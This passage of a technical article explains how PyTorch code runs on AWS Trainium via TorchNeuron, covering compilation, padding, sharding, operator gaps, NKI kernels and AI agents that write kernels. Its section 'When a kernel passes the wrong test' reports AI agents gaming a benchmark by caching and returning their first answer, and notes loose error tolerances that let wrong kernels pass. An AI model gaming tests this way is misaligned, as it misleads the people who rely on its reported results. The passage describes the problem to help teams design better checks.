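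TorchNeuron therefore saves every NEFF on disk. It identifies each one by the exact StableHLO description, the compiler's settings and the compiler's version. A restarted program can reuse its old NEFFs, but if the developer changes a calculation or installs a new compiler, TorchNeuron has to recompile the affected graphs. The first run after a Neuron upgrade is likely to be slow. A second cache stores the StableHLO descriptions, so TorchNeuron can skip the translation stage as well.

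When hundreds of machines run the same model, they can share a cache on a network disk instead of each compiling their own copy. AWS also describes compiling on ordinary servers and passing the NEFFs to the Trainium machines, so customers don't pay for an AI chip that sits idle while the compiler runs.

Amazon has made the compiler faster. According to its release notes for Neuron 2.33, the backward pass of one large mixture-of-experts model (a model that uses only some of its parts for each word) now compiles more than 20 times faster. The notes list several other speedups of similar size, each for one stage of compilation or one model. One of these improvements reduced total compile time across Amazon's internal benchmarks by 12%, which is probably a more typical gain.

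The notes also list faults that had produced wrong results, including one in `torch.prod`, which multiplies the values in an array together. Eager mode and `torch.compile` both depend on Amazon's compiler, so a developer who gets a suspicious result can't rule out a compiler fault by switching from one to the other. Running the same calculation on an ordinary processor and comparing the results is a safer check.

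### When inputs have many lengths

The need for fixed shapes is particularly awkward for language models because texts vary in length. Before PyTorch runs a compiled function, it checks conditions called guards. If the compiler assumed 600 tokens (the words or word fragments that a model processes) and the next text has 601, a guard fails and PyTorch compiles the function again. On a GPU, PyTorch can then compile a version that accepts a range of lengths, but on Trainium developers have to set `dynamic=False`, as *AWS, Trainium을 CUDA처럼 PyTorch 장치로 쓰는 네이티브 백엔드 TorchNeuron 공개* explains, so every new length needs its own program.

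The usual solution is padding. The developer chooses a few lengths and fills each text with dummy tokens up to the next permitted length. A mask makes the model ignore the dummy tokens, but the chip still spends time processing them.

Suppose a model receives texts of 1 to 2,048 tokens, every length is equally likely, and each new length takes two minutes to compile.

| Permitted lengths | Programs to compile | Compile time | Tokens processed per real token |
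|---|---|---|---|
| Every length | 2,048 | about 68 hours | 1.00 |
| Eight: 256, 512, 768 and so on up to 2,048 | 8 | 16 minutes | 1.12 |
| Four: 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 | 4 | 8 minutes | 1.34 |
| One: 2,048 | 1 | 2 minutes | 2.00 |

Compiling for eight lengths instead of every length removes nearly all the compilation and adds only 12% to the number of tokens. Reducing the eight lengths to one saves another 14 minutes, once, but nearly doubles the work for as long as the model runs. In this example, eight lengths would be the sensible choice for any model that runs for more than a few hours. The lengths of real texts are rarely spread so evenly, so a team would do better to choose lengths that match its own data.

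The first row is a worst case that a program would not reach, because PyTorch limits how many times it recompiles a function and after that runs new lengths in eager mode. On Trainium, however, eager mode still has to compile each operator for each new length.

AWS's vLLM plug-in compiles a separate NEFF for every combination of text length and batch size, the number of texts that the model processes together. Eight lengths and four batch sizes therefore make 32 programs. The plug-in compiles them when the server starts, so more combinations mean a longer wait before the server can answer its first user, unless the NEFFs are already in the cache.

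Generating text raises the same difficulty. As a model writes, it stores some of its calculations for every earlier token in a memory called the KV cache to avoid repeating them. If the cache grew with each token, every token would bring a new shape. Hugging Face and AWS therefore strongly recommend a static cache, which reserves space for the longest permitted text at the start and masks the unused part. The cache then takes up as much memory for a short text as for a long one.

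### Spreading training over many cores

Training soon requires more memory than a single core has. With a common training method, a model needs about 16 bytes per parameter: two for the parameter, two for its gradient (the direction in which to adjust it), and twelve for the more precise copies and running averages that the optimiser keeps. A model with eight billion parameters therefore needs about 119 GiB before it processes any data, but a Trainium2 chip has only 96 GiB.

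Developers divide such a model with PyTorch's own tools for distributed training, which TorchNeuron supports. The simplest, Distributed Data Parallel, gives every core a complete copy of the model and a different share of the data. This speeds up training but requires the whole model to fit on one core.

Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP) also divides the model. If the eight-billion-parameter model were split across the 16 cores of two Trainium2 chips, each core would permanently hold about 7.5 GiB of it. Before the cores calculate a layer, they collect its full parameters from one another, and afterwards they discard the borrowed parts. This saves memory but requires more communication. According to AWS, programs that use FSDP need no configuration changes to run on Trainium.

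Tensor parallelism divides a single operator across cores. In the GELU example, eight cores could each take 512 of the 4,096 columns of `W`. Each core would multiply all of `x` by its own 4 MiB piece and produce a 4 MiB piece of the output, which fits easily into its working memory. The cores would not have to exchange data until a later step needed the complete rows.

PyTorch's DTensor (distributed tensor) tracks which core has which piece, so the model's code can still treat `W` as one matrix. Ray's *Get started with 2D Parallelism (Tensor + Data Parallelism) using FSDP2*, a tutorial for GPUs, uses DTensor to divide each layer among some devices and FSDP to divide the data among others. TorchNeuron supports both tools, but a developer who adapts such a program has to choose again how many cores share each layer.

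That decision is different on Trainium because PyTorch treats each NeuronCore as a device, whereas an Nvidia GPU is usually a single device. Eight cores sharing 96 GiB average 12 GiB each, far less than the 80 GB on an Nvidia H100, so a batch size or a division of the model that suits the GPU may not fit. The compiler can join neighbouring cores into one larger "logical" core that combines their memory and computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator* describes groups of four, while AWS's compiler notes mostly concern groups of two. Until Neuron 2.33, a hand-written kernel set up for a different group size from the rest of the program could compile without an error and give wrong results, but the compiler now rejects it.

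Pipeline parallelism places different layers on different cores, and each core passes its results to the next. To keep every core busy, PyTorch splits each batch into smaller parts, so that one core can work on the second part while the next core handles the first. On Trainium, developers must also configure Amazon's high-speed network interface, EFA, even if all the cores are in the same server. Someone moving a pipeline-parallel program from Nvidia GPUs therefore has to change the machine's setup as well as the device name.

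## How much existing PyTorch code runs without changes?

AWS advertises on its Neuron product page that PyTorch code runs "unchanged" on Trainium. It is more careful in its technical overview of TorchNeuron, where it says that "many" kinds of model run natively, including language, vision and video models, and explains what happens to code that is only partly supported. Changing the device name may well be enough for a standard language model with fixed-size inputs. Programs that use rarer operators or number formats can run slowly, stop with an error or give less precise results.

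### When an operator is missing

PyTorch has well over a thousand operators, and TorchNeuron lacks Trainium versions of some. In eager mode, these operators run on the ordinary processor (CPU) with a warning, and the program has to copy their inputs from the Trainium chip to the CPU and the results back.

Suppose the missing operator works on one of the 32 MiB matrices from the GELU example, and the connection between chip and CPU carries an assumed 50 gigabytes per second. Copying the matrix both ways takes about 1.3 milliseconds, roughly six times as long as the 0.2 milliseconds Trainium2 needs at its peak speed to multiply two matrices of this size. If the operator appears once in each of a model's 32 layers, copying adds 43 milliseconds to every pass through the model. A missing operator that runs only once, while the program loads its data, adds very little to the total running time.

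A missing operator causes a more serious problem under `torch.compile` than in eager mode. If PyTorch captures the operator in a graph and TorchNeuron can't translate it for the chip, compilation fails by default. A successful trial in eager mode is therefore weak evidence that the program will run when the developer compiles it for production.

Developers can get around the error by keeping the operator out of the graph:

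```python
@torch.compiler.disable
def rare_step(x):
    return missing_operator(x)
```

This creates a graph break around `rare_step`, which then runs in eager mode and can use the CPU. The edit is small, but it brings back the copying delay and rules out `fullgraph=True`. A team that wants full speed has to replace the operator with supported ones or write a kernel for it.

AWS publishes a table that lists support for each operator and explains how to detect operators that run on the CPU. Developers can avoid some surprises by checking a model against this table before renting a chip.

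### Documented limits

Some limits apply to whole groups of PyTorch features. Frontier, citing AWS's release notes, reports that the beta excludes or restricts sparse tensors, forward-mode differentiation, changing input sizes, and some attention and quantisation features. AWS's overview also lists limits on number formats. The table gives an example of code to check for each limit.

| Limit | Code to check | What to expect |
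|---|---|---|
| Changing input sizes | `torch.compile(net, backend="neuron", dynamic=True)` | Compiler error |
| Sparse tensors | `torch.nn.Embedding(n, 64, sparse=True)` | Excluded or restricted |
| Forward-mode differentiation | `torch.func.jvp(f, (x,), (v,))` | Excluded or restricted |
| Attention | Less common options of `scaled_dot_product_attention` | Some unsupported |
| Quantisation (storing numbers in fewer bits) | `torch.quantize_per_tensor(x, 0.1, 0, torch.qint8)` | Some unsupported |
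| 64-bit decimals (float64) | `x.double()` | Runs as 32-bit |
| 8-bit decimals (FP8) | `x.to(torch.float8_e4m3fn)` | Trainium3 only |

Variable input sizes probably affect the most programs. The compiled example in Simpson's launch post omits `dynamic=False`, the setting that AWS prescribes for the error in the first row. The example probably works if every batch has the same shape, but a program that processes texts of different lengths needs changes beyond those in the launch post.

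Some operations produce results whose size depends on the values in the input, even when the input size is fixed. For example, `x[x > 0]` keeps only the positive values in `x`. Under `torch.compile`, this normally breaks the graph. The developer can instead write `torch.where(x > 0, x, 0)`, which keeps the original size and replaces the other values with zeros. The sum stays the same, but to get the same average, the developer has to divide the sum by the number of positive values so that the zeros don't lower it.

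Frontier treats sparse tensors, changing tensor sizes and unsupported quantisation as blockers during the beta. For changing sizes this seems too pessimistic, since padding solves the problem for many language models with moderate overhead. Sparse tensors are harder to replace. They store only the nonzero entries of an array, and recommendation systems use them to train very large tables with one row for each product or user. If a table has ten million rows of 64 values at 32-bit precision and a batch of data involves 10,000 of those rows, the sparse gradient takes up about 2.6 megabytes. Without sparse tensors, PyTorch creates a gradient for the whole table, which takes up about 2.6 gigabytes and is almost entirely zeros.

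Few developers will notice the lack of forward-mode differentiation, because ordinary training relies on the backward pass. Forward mode calculates how the output changes when the input moves in one chosen direction. Physics simulations and some newer methods for training image generators use it. Two backward passes can produce the same result, though usually more slowly.

The limit on float64 is easier to overlook because the program keeps running. A float64 number has about 16 significant digits, while a float32 number has about seven. Adding 0.000000001 to 1 and then subtracting 1 gives roughly 0.000000001 in float64 but zero in float32. Most AI models train in 16- or 32-bit formats, so the limit doesn't affect them, but a scientific program that subtracts nearly equal numbers may run unchanged on Trainium and give a useless answer.

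Programs that use large whole numbers, such as ten-digit customer numbers, need a similar check before anyone relies on their results. PyTorch stores integers in 64 bits by default, and AWS says in its overview that Trainium runs them natively "for supported operations". But AWS says in the compiler's release notes that the default setting converts 64-bit integers to 32 bits, which can't represent anything above 2,147,483,647. The two statements are consistent only if TorchNeuron changes that setting itself.

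AWS plans to make 64-bit arithmetic the compiler's default in the next release, after postponing the change once. Operations without native support, including matrix multiplication and powers of 64-bit integers, will then stop with an error. This is safer than losing digits, but some code that runs today may fail after an upgrade.

FP8 support determines which chip some customers need. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 gigabytes in FP8, which fits in the memory of one Trainium2 chip (about 103 gigabytes). But TorchNeuron supports FP8 only on Trainium3, so a developer using Trainium2 would have to convert the model to a 16-bit format. The model would then take up 140 gigabytes and need at least two chips.

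TorchNeuron supports complex numbers, which some language models use to encode the position of each word. The compiler's notes list the supported operations, including addition, multiplication and square roots. The list does not include the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies and is common in audio models. TorchNeuron might be able to build one from the supported operations, but developers would need to check.

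### What PyTorch's own tests show

PyTorch's developers test an operator by running it on sample inputs and comparing the output with a trusted result. Makers of other chips can reuse these tests. Futurum's *PyTorch Grows Up*, an analyst firm's article on PyTorch for business users, cites engineers from the Chinese company Huawei who counted more than 580,000 reusable tests. Their figure is for a setup that skips tests a chip can't run.

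Amazon ran PyTorch's tests on TorchNeuron in August 2026, two months before the public beta. Frontier's figures, which it attributes to AWS's release notes, give this breakdown:

| Outcome | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Test ran | 85,000 |
| PyTorch's normal rules skipped the test | 30,000 |
| Amazon excluded the test because the operator has no Trainium version | 22,000 |
| Amazon excluded the test for another reason | 17,000 |
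| Total | 154,000 |

Amazon's 39,000 exclusions make up about 25% of all test outcomes. PyTorch skips some tests on every chip, so the normal skips aren't evidence about Trainium. Without those skips, the excluded share rises to 31%. Some of the tests that ran may also have failed, so TorchNeuron passed at most 69% of the tests that applied to it.

As Frontier points out, this is not the share of real programs that fail. PyTorch repeats its tests for many combinations of operator, number format and options, and each combination counts once. Matrix multiplication, which nearly every model uses, has no more weight than a rarely used operator with the same number of tests. Amazon might also exclude an operator in one format while supporting it in bfloat16, which most developers would use for training on Trainium.

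Some of the 17,000 other exclusions may come from the lack of float64. PyTorch normally checks gradients by changing an input slightly and measuring the effect on the output, which requires float64 precision. A chip that can't run this check can still calculate gradients well enough for training.

The gaps in operator support must be unevenly spread. If a random quarter of all operators were missing, a model that used 50 different operators would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of being fully supported. Yet many popular models run on Trainium, so Amazon must have covered the common operators first. The test figures are therefore a better guide for a researcher who uses unusual operators than for a company that runs a well-known language model.

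Tests of single operators can also make a backend look better than it is, because operators that work separately may fail when combined. Until Neuron 2.33, some models on Trainium3 failed to compile when they converted numbers to an 8-bit format directly after a common scaling step called RMSNorm. The compiler could also crash on Mamba models, a type of state-space model (which processes text by updating a running summary of it). AWS has fixed both faults, but new combinations of operators can reveal others.

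The same release notes list other faults that had affected results rather than compilation. In attention, the part of a language model that relates words to one another, the compiler could produce "not a number" values when a mask hid every entry in a row, and these values spread through later calculations. Padding can create such rows, so developers who followed Amazon's advice on text lengths could have encountered this fault. The release also changed the result of converting large integers to smaller types. Converting 300 to an 8-bit integer used to give 127, the largest value that fits, but now gives 44, as it does on a CPU.

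### How Amazon checks whole programs

In addition to PyTorch's tests, Amazon evaluates complete models. Amazon Science's *The science behind TorchNeuron, Amazon’s new PyTorch backend for AWS Trainium chips* (2026) describes this evaluation as thorough and "driven by agentic AI", meaning AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Agents suit this work because testing a model means setting it up, running it, investigating any error and trying again, and there are far more public models than a human team could check. Agents could catch many of the numerical faults above if they compare every output with that of a CPU or GPU, but they would miss most of them if they only confirm that a model finishes.

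Amazon also gives its customers instructions, called skills, for AI coding agents. One skill moves a model from Hugging Face to Amazon's vLLM plug-in. Another checks that the moved model gives equivalent results. AWS has supported this second skill for vLLM since August 2026. These skills could greatly reduce the work of changing code. They also show that Amazon expects some models to need changes.

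Amazon's comparison of one training script on Trainium and on a conventional chip tests many operators together. Training repeats these operators thousands of times, and an error in one step carries over to the next, so a close match between the two runs is reasonable evidence that the operators work. It is weaker evidence that they have no small errors, because training tolerates some noise.

A team can repeat the comparison with its own program by starting from the same parameters on a GPU and on Trainium, feeding in the same data in the same order, and comparing the model's error after each step. Two GPU runs with different random seeds give a rough idea of how much difference in error is harmless.

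### Which libraries and models run

Most developers take a finished model from a library instead of building their own from individual operators, so library support matters more to them than the test figures. Five Hugging Face libraries treat Trainium as an ordinary PyTorch device. Transformers and Diffusers supply the models, Accelerate spreads work over several chips, and PEFT and TRL help developers adapt existing models.

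TorchNeuron runs the same model code from Transformers that a GPU runs, so in principle any model in the library could work. *Does Your Model Run on AWS Trainium?* (Corvoysier, 2026) presents a public lookup page for the most popular models on Hugging Face. For each model, the page shows whether it runs unmodified, how many Trainium cores it used, how long the run took, including compilation, and how much memory it needed. The page also provides the script so developers can repeat the run.

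This is the most useful public evidence on the "no rewrite" claim because it comes from tests of whole models, with a result for each. But the models are popular ones, which Amazon and Hugging Face have the most reason to fix. A company that has changed a model's design can't assume the original's result still applies.

Getting models to run has also taken work by specialists. In *Taking Trainium3 to the Track*, Corvoysier (2026) describes how the Hugging Face team had a 64-core Trainium3 server for a month and spent most of that time testing models "and getting more of them to work". The team then used half of the server to generate video and sound with LTX-2.5, a model from Lightricks. Later users benefit from such work without changing their own code, but only if someone has done it for their model.

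Software for large-scale training and for serving models to users has shorter lists of supported models. The table combines AWS's release posts, its TorchNeuron overview and the tutorials in AWS's documentation.

| Software | Purpose | Models that AWS names |
|---|---|---|
| TorchTitan | Training on many chips | Llama, DeepSeek, GPT-OSS, Qwen3 |
| vLLM plug-in | Serving language models | Llama 3, GPT-OSS, Qwen3-32B, and Qwen3 versions for images, speech and text search |
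| vLLM Omni plug-in | Generating video | Wan 2.2 |
| SGLang plug-in (preview) | Serving language, image and video models | GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi-K3, GLM-5.2, Qwen3, FLUX.1-dev, Wan 2.2 |

The vLLM list is short because the plug-in implements each model itself. A model that runs through Transformers on Trainium may be unavailable in vLLM until someone adds it, and AWS publishes a guide to adding models. On Nvidia GPUs, vLLM runs many more models.

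SGLang, another widely used program for serving models, became available on Trainium as a public preview on 12 November 2026. It runs language models on Trainium3 and image and video models on Trainium2, so a company that rents Trainium2 servers for a chatbot can't use SGLang yet.

Two of Amazon's early customers did more than change a device name. Frontier reports that Cartesia ran a standard voice program with limited changes to its PyTorch code, but was still writing Trainium kernels for the parts where speed mattered most. Deepgram, another voice AI company, worked with AWS for several months before reporting its results.

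## What happens to code written directly for Nvidia GPUs?

TorchNeuron has its own implementations of PyTorch's operators, but it cannot run or translate kernels written in CUDA. A custom CUDA kernel reaches PyTorch as Nvidia GPU machine code, which another chip's compiler cannot use. AMD offers tools that translate CUDA source code for its own GPUs, which run large groups of threads much as Nvidia's do. Trainium works differently, so a kernel for it needs a different structure.

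Fast AI systems contain many kernels written directly for Nvidia GPUs because PyTorch's standard operators often move too much data. The best-known example is FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022.

### Why FlashAttention depends on the chip

In attention, a language model calculates three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares each query with every key to get a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The output for each token is the weighted average of the values. In matrix form, this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a query.

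Suppose a text has 8,192 tokens and d is 128. In 16-bit numbers, the queries, keys, values and outputs take up 2 MiB each, but the matrix of scores has 67 million entries and takes up 128 MiB. If separate operators write the scores, read them back, write the weights and read those back, they move 512 MiB to and from main memory. At Trainium2's peak rates, moving that data takes about 185 microseconds, while the matrix multiplications take about 52 microseconds. A model repeats the calculation for dozens of attention "heads" in every layer.

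FlashAttention gets the same result without ever storing the full matrix. It goes through the keys and values in blocks and keeps three running quantities for each query: the largest score so far (m), the sum of the unscaled weights (l) and the weighted total of the values (o). When a new block arrives with scores s and values v, it updates them:

```
m_new = max(m, largest s)
l_new = exp(m - m_new) * l + sum(exp(s - m_new))
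o_new = exp(m - m_new) * o + sum(exp(s - m_new) * v)
```

For example, suppose the first block has scores 2 and 1 and values 10 and 20. Then m is 2, l is 1.37 and o is 17.4. The second block has one score, 3, with value 30. The largest score is now 3, so FlashAttention multiplies the old l and o by exp(-1), or 0.37, and adds the new terms. Now l is 1.50 and o is 36.4. Dividing o by l gives 24.2, the same answer as an ordinary softmax over all three scores.

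The formulas work on any chip, but a fast implementation has to be written for a specific one. An Nvidia H100 has 132 processors with up to 228 KB of fast shared memory each, so a kernel has to load the keys and values in small blocks. A Trainium2 core has 28 MiB of working memory (SBUF), enough to hold all 4 MiB of keys and values in this example. The programmer also has to keep the matrix hardware busy while other parts of the chip calculate exponentials, and the best way to schedule this work differs from chip to chip.

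Optimizing code can take years even for a new Nvidia chip. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *AccelOpt* that attention kernels took about a year after the H100's release to reach 37% of the chip's peak speed, and another year to approach 85%.

When a program calls PyTorch's built-in attention operator, the backend chooses the kernel, but developers must edit a program that calls the FlashAttention package directly before it can run on Trainium. Amazon has written its own versions of FlashAttention for Trainium, and according to AWS's *NKI Samples*, an older Amazon library used one automatically whenever it compiled a Llama model.

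### Writing a kernel for Trainium

Developers who need a kernel that Amazon doesn't supply can write it in NKI, Amazon's kernel language. In *AWS to Open Source SDK for Optimizing AI Processor Performance*, David Nalley of AWS describes NKI's users as developers who "need to squeeze every ounce of performance".

Amazon's compiler normally simplifies the model's graph, divides the work into loops, chooses instructions, and then assigns memory and orders the instructions. According to AWS's *Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI)*, an NKI kernel skips the first three stages, so the programmer makes those decisions. The basic unit of work is a tile, a block of an array that fits in on-chip memory. A tile's first dimension can be at most 128 because SBUF, an on-chip memory, has 128 parallel sections.

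This kernel averages two matrices. For brevity, it assumes that they have the same shape and that the number of rows is a multiple of 128:

```python
import nki
import nki.language as nl
import nki.isa as nisa

@nki.jit
def average(x, y):
    rows, cols = x.shape
    out = nl.ndarray((rows, cols), dtype=x.dtype, buffer=nl.shared_hbm)
    for r in range(0, rows, 128):
        a = nl.ndarray((128, cols), dtype=x.dtype, buffer=nl.sbuf)
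        b = nl.ndarray((128, cols), dtype=x.dtype, buffer=nl.sbuf)
        nisa.dma_copy(dst=a, src=x[r:r + 128, :])
        nisa.dma_copy(dst=b, src=y[r:r + 128, :])
        nisa.tensor_tensor(dst=a, data1=a, data2=b, op=nl.add)
        nisa.tensor_scalar(dst=a, data=a, op0=nl.multiply, operand0=0.5)
        nisa.dma_copy(dst=out[r:r + 128, :], src=a)
    return out
```

The first `nl.ndarray` reserves space for the result in main memory, which NKI calls HBM. Each pass of the loop then reserves two tiles in SBUF and copies 128 rows of each input into them. `tensor_tensor` adds the tiles, `tensor_scalar` halves the sum, and the last line copies the result to main memory.

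For two bfloat16 matrices of 512 rows and 1,024 columns, the loop runs four times. The kernel reads 2 MiB and writes 1 MiB. Two separate PyTorch operators would also write the sum to main memory and read it back, moving 5 MiB in total.

Each function in `nki.isa` corresponds to a hardware operation. For example, `nisa.nc_matmul` uses the Tensor Engine to matrix-multiply a 128×128 tile by a 128×512 tile. The programmer writes the steps in order, but the compiler can rearrange steps that don't depend on each other, so the chip can fetch the next rows while it averages the current ones. Developers who want less control can use functions such as `nl.softmax` and let the compiler choose the instructions.

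The `@nki.jit` decorator marks the function for compilation. According to AWS's *NKI Language Guide*, NKI runs the Python code once to record the operations, replacing the loop with a copy of its body for each iteration. With 512 rows, the recorded program has four copies. With about a million rows, it would have 8,192, so the programmer should use `nl.fori_loop`, which keeps the loop on the chip.

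NKI then stores the compiled kernel and reuses it for inputs of the same shape and type. If the factor 0.5 came from a global variable and the developer later changed that variable, ordinary Python would use the new value, but NKI could reuse the old kernel and return wrong results without an error.

To make the kernel a PyTorch operator, the developer registers it with `@nki_op`. Training also needs a backward function, which tells PyTorch how a change in each input affects the output:

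```python
import torch
from torch_neuronx import nki_op

@nki_op("demo::average", mutates_args={})
def average_op(x: torch.Tensor, y: torch.Tensor) -> torch.Tensor:
    return average(x, y)

def average_backward(ctx, grad):
    return grad * 0.5, grad * 0.5

average_op.register_autograd(average_backward)
```

The operator works in eager mode and under `torch.compile`, where it can be part of a larger graph without breaking it. Here the backward function takes one line because each input contributes half of the output. FlashAttention needs a large, separate kernel for its backward pass, which recalculates the attention weights block by block because the forward pass didn't store them.

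### How NKI compares with CUDA C++ and Triton

A CUDA C++ version of the same kernel describes the work of one thread on one pair of numbers:

```cpp
__global__ void average(const float* x, const float* y, float* out, int n) {
    int i = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
    if (i < n) out[i] = 0.5f * (x[i] + y[i]);
}
```

The GPU runs thousands of these threads at once, and its caches automatically keep recently used data close to the processors. Trainium has no automatic caches, according to AWS's *About Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI)*, so its software has to specify every movement of data. This makes NKI harder to use than CUDA for simple kernels. The difference is smaller for a kernel like FlashAttention, because CUDA programmers also place its data in on-chip memory by hand.

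Triton, a Python-like language that OpenAI released in 2021, lies between the two. The programmer describes the work on a block of numbers, and Triton's compiler divides it among threads and manages how data moves through the chip. Triton has compilers for Nvidia, AMD and Intel GPUs, so the same source code can run on all three, though it often needs tuning for each. Helion, a higher-level language from the PyTorch team, can generate Triton code and test many settings to find a fast version.

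AWS does not present Triton or Helion as a way to program Trainium. It lists eager mode, `torch.compile` and NKI as the three levels of performance control in TorchNeuron. On Nvidia GPUs, `torch.compile` produces Triton kernels through TorchInductor, which TorchNeuron bypasses. A team with its own Triton or Helion kernels will therefore probably have to rewrite them in NKI, unless it finds a suitable compiler outside Amazon's documented tools.

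Triton kernels should be easier to rewrite for Trainium than CUDA C++ kernels, because they already divide the work into blocks. AWS describes NKI's syntax as similar to Triton and to NumPy, the usual Python library for arrays. AWS also offers NKIPy, a layer on top of NKI with a NumPy-like interface. Nvidia is moving in the same direction with Tile IR, which its *Programming Model* describes as an extension of CUDA for programming with tiles. CUDA code in this style still won't run on Trainium, but it may be easier to rewrite than code for individual threads.

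### Ready-made kernels and a changing language

Amazon advises developers to check its NKI Library before writing a kernel. The library began in December 2025 with seven kernels, including two for attention. Amazon has since announced 90 more, covering attention, mixture-of-experts models, state-space models and training in 8-bit formats. It labelled 81 of the 97 "experimental" when it introduced them.

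Many developers use Amazon's kernels without knowing it, because the Neuron compiler inserts some automatically and the vLLM plug-in includes others. These kernels provide much of what companies need to run popular models. The October 2026 release added a FlashAttention-2 kernel for Trainium3, but only for the forward pass, so a team that wants to train with it needs a matching backward kernel.

Amazon released six versions of NKI between February and October 2026. The table shows how the last five affected existing kernels, based on AWS's release posts and *NKI Migration Guides*.

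| NKI version | Date in 2026 | Effect on existing kernels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3.0 | 9 April | Every kernel needed an update, and a model could not mix old and new kernels |
| 0.4.0 | 21 May | Kernels that used the old `neuronxcc.nki` names stopped compiling |
| 0.5.0 | 7 July | A few functions became stricter, but most kernels needed no change |
| 0.6.0 | 17 August | AWS deprecated two ways of writing loops that run on the chip |
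| 0.7.0 | 19 October | AWS told developers to replace those loops, and `==` on custom objects changed its meaning |

AWS called NKI 0.3.0 stable, but four more versions followed in just over six months. Amazon's documentation has lagged behind these changes. An April 2026 copy of the AWS tutorial *NKI Kernel as a Framework Custom Operator* includes a `platform_target` setting that causes an error in version 0.3.0. CUDA code from years ago often still compiles, but a team that moves a kernel to NKI should plan for regular maintenance as well as the first rewrite.

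Since April 2026, an experimental simulator from Amazon has let developers run NKI kernels on an ordinary computer and check their results without renting a Trainium chip. The simulator doesn't show how fast the kernels would run on the chip.

### Can AI do the porting?

On 30 April 2026, Amazon released its first skills for AI coding agents such as Claude Code and its own Kiro. The skills help an agent write an NKI kernel, fix compiler errors, and find out why the kernel is slow. AWS lists PyTorch code, NumPy code and plain-language descriptions as starting points for a new kernel, but not CUDA code. Leaving out CUDA makes sense for FlashAttention, since a line-by-line translation would keep the small blocks that suit a GPU.

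Amazon's first skill for moving whole models, from May 2026, moved them to NxD Inference, the library that the vLLM plug-in is replacing. Amazon's skill for the plug-in came three months later. If agents can repeat such moves with little effort, Amazon's frequent changes will matter less.

The best evidence on whether AI can write correct Trainium kernels comes from Amazon's own researchers. *NKI-Agent* (Tang, Huan and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 150 tasks, each defined by a PyTorch program. The agent could compile its kernel, run it on a Trainium chip with random inputs, compare the output with PyTorch's, and try again, for up to ten rounds. It solved 116 tasks (77%), compared with nine (6%) when it had one attempt and no tools. Its success rate with tools was 84% on single operations and 74% on full model components, such as a transformer layer.

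The large gap suggests that the model knew little about NKI but could learn from error messages. In one example, the agent first called `nl.matmul`, a function that didn't exist, so the compiler rejected it. AWS introduced a function of that name in April 2026, so a model's knowledge of NKI can be wrong because it is out of date. The tests used the first Trainium chip and an old version of Neuron, so the exact percentages may not apply to TorchNeuron. Tang and colleagues also didn't measure speed, the main reason to write a kernel by hand.

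Zhang and colleagues, from Stanford, AWS and the University of Toronto, built AccelOpt to make working kernels faster. One AI model uses measurements of a kernel's performance to plan a change, another writes the new code, and a third records what worked for later rounds. The system keeps the six best kernels in each round and tries 12 plans for each kernel, with two attempts per plan. Over 16 rounds, this makes 2,304 attempts per task.

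They tested it on NKIBench, a set of 14 kernels from real language models. Amazon's compiler had generated most of the starting versions. For each kernel, they calculated the shortest time the chip's memory bandwidth and arithmetic speed would allow, and divided it by the measured time. The average rose from 45% of this theoretical peak to 59% on Trainium2, and from 49% to 61% on the first Trainium chip.

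With the open model gpt-oss-120b in every role, AccelOpt made the kernels about 1.24 times as fast for $139, or around $10 per kernel. Repeatedly asking Claude Sonnet 4 for a better kernel achieved a similar speedup for $5,807. These figures include the cost of the AI models but not of the Trainium chips that ran the tests. Even so, $10 is very little compared with the cost of an engineer's time, so it makes sense to try an agent first on almost any kernel with a good automatic test.

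AccelOpt also did slightly better than Amazon's best tutorial version of a Mamba kernel, reaching 54.6% of peak compared with 52.7%. A tutorial kernel is fairly easy to beat, however, because its author may have put clarity before speed. AccelOpt made almost no progress on one small matrix problem that used only half of the Tensor Engine's natural width. The study left out kernels that communicate between chips, which large models need.

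Research on other hardware suggests that agents still fall behind on the most carefully tuned code. *MaxKernel* (2026) found that AI-written kernels for Google's TPUs usually matched expert versions. The exception was ragged paged attention, which handles texts of different lengths when a model serves many users. The expert's kernel was 4.65 times as fast as the baseline, compared with 1.42 times for the agent's. In *KernelShift* (2026), agents beat several general-purpose libraries on Arm processors, but the best reached only 70% of the speed of Arm's specialised kernels. The kernels that tie companies most closely to Nvidia, such as those for attention, resemble these harder cases.

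Even if the GPU version of a program can't run on a new chip, it can help an agent optimise the program for that chip. *TrainBridge* (2026) uses evidence from GPU compilation to guide agents that optimise training code for a neural processing unit (a chip designed for AI). On four additional workloads, the optimised code ran 1.25 to 2.22 times as fast as the first version on that chip.

### When a kernel passes the wrong test

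Agents optimise for the test they receive, and a useless kernel can pass a poorly designed test. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes some GPU kernels that appeared to be more than 1,000 times as fast as the baseline. The test reused the same inputs, so a kernel could pass the correctness check by storing its first answer and returning it every time, without repeating the calculation.

Using new inputs for every timed run prevents this trick. Comparing the result with the chip's theoretical peak also exposes it, because a kernel that starts at 49% of peak can't become more than about twice as fast. Subtler errors need better correctness checks. Tang and colleagues allowed an absolute error of 0.001 plus 0.1% of the correct value. In attention over 8,192 tokens with standard random inputs, a typical output is only about 0.02, so an error of 5% could pass. AccelOpt's test avoids this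 problem by comparing the total error with the size of the whole output, but it can miss a few badly wrong entries, so a careful team would use both checks.

Random inputs also miss rare cases, such as the fully masked attention rows that caused a fault in Amazon's compiler. Someone has to know about such cases and add them to the test. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, people set the rules for testing and stepped in when the agents stopped making progress. *Exploiting Native Hardware Heterogeneity* (2026) used an agent to optimise a Trainium kernel and added constraints from human experts.

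A good test needs a trusted reference to compare with. A developer replacing a standard operator can use PyTorch's version, and Amazon now supplies a PyTorch reference with each new kernel in its library. A company whose only description of a calculation is an old CUDA kernel has to write a reference first, and should check it against the original on an Nvidia GPU before an agent starts on the Trainium version.

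## What speed and cost have been measured?

A model that gives correct results on Trainium is worth moving only if it runs fast enough for the price. Amazon has published many speed figures, but most compare Trainium with Amazon's own earlier products. The most detailed comparison with Nvidia, from late November 2026, covers running a model but not training one.

### Amazon's comparisons with itself

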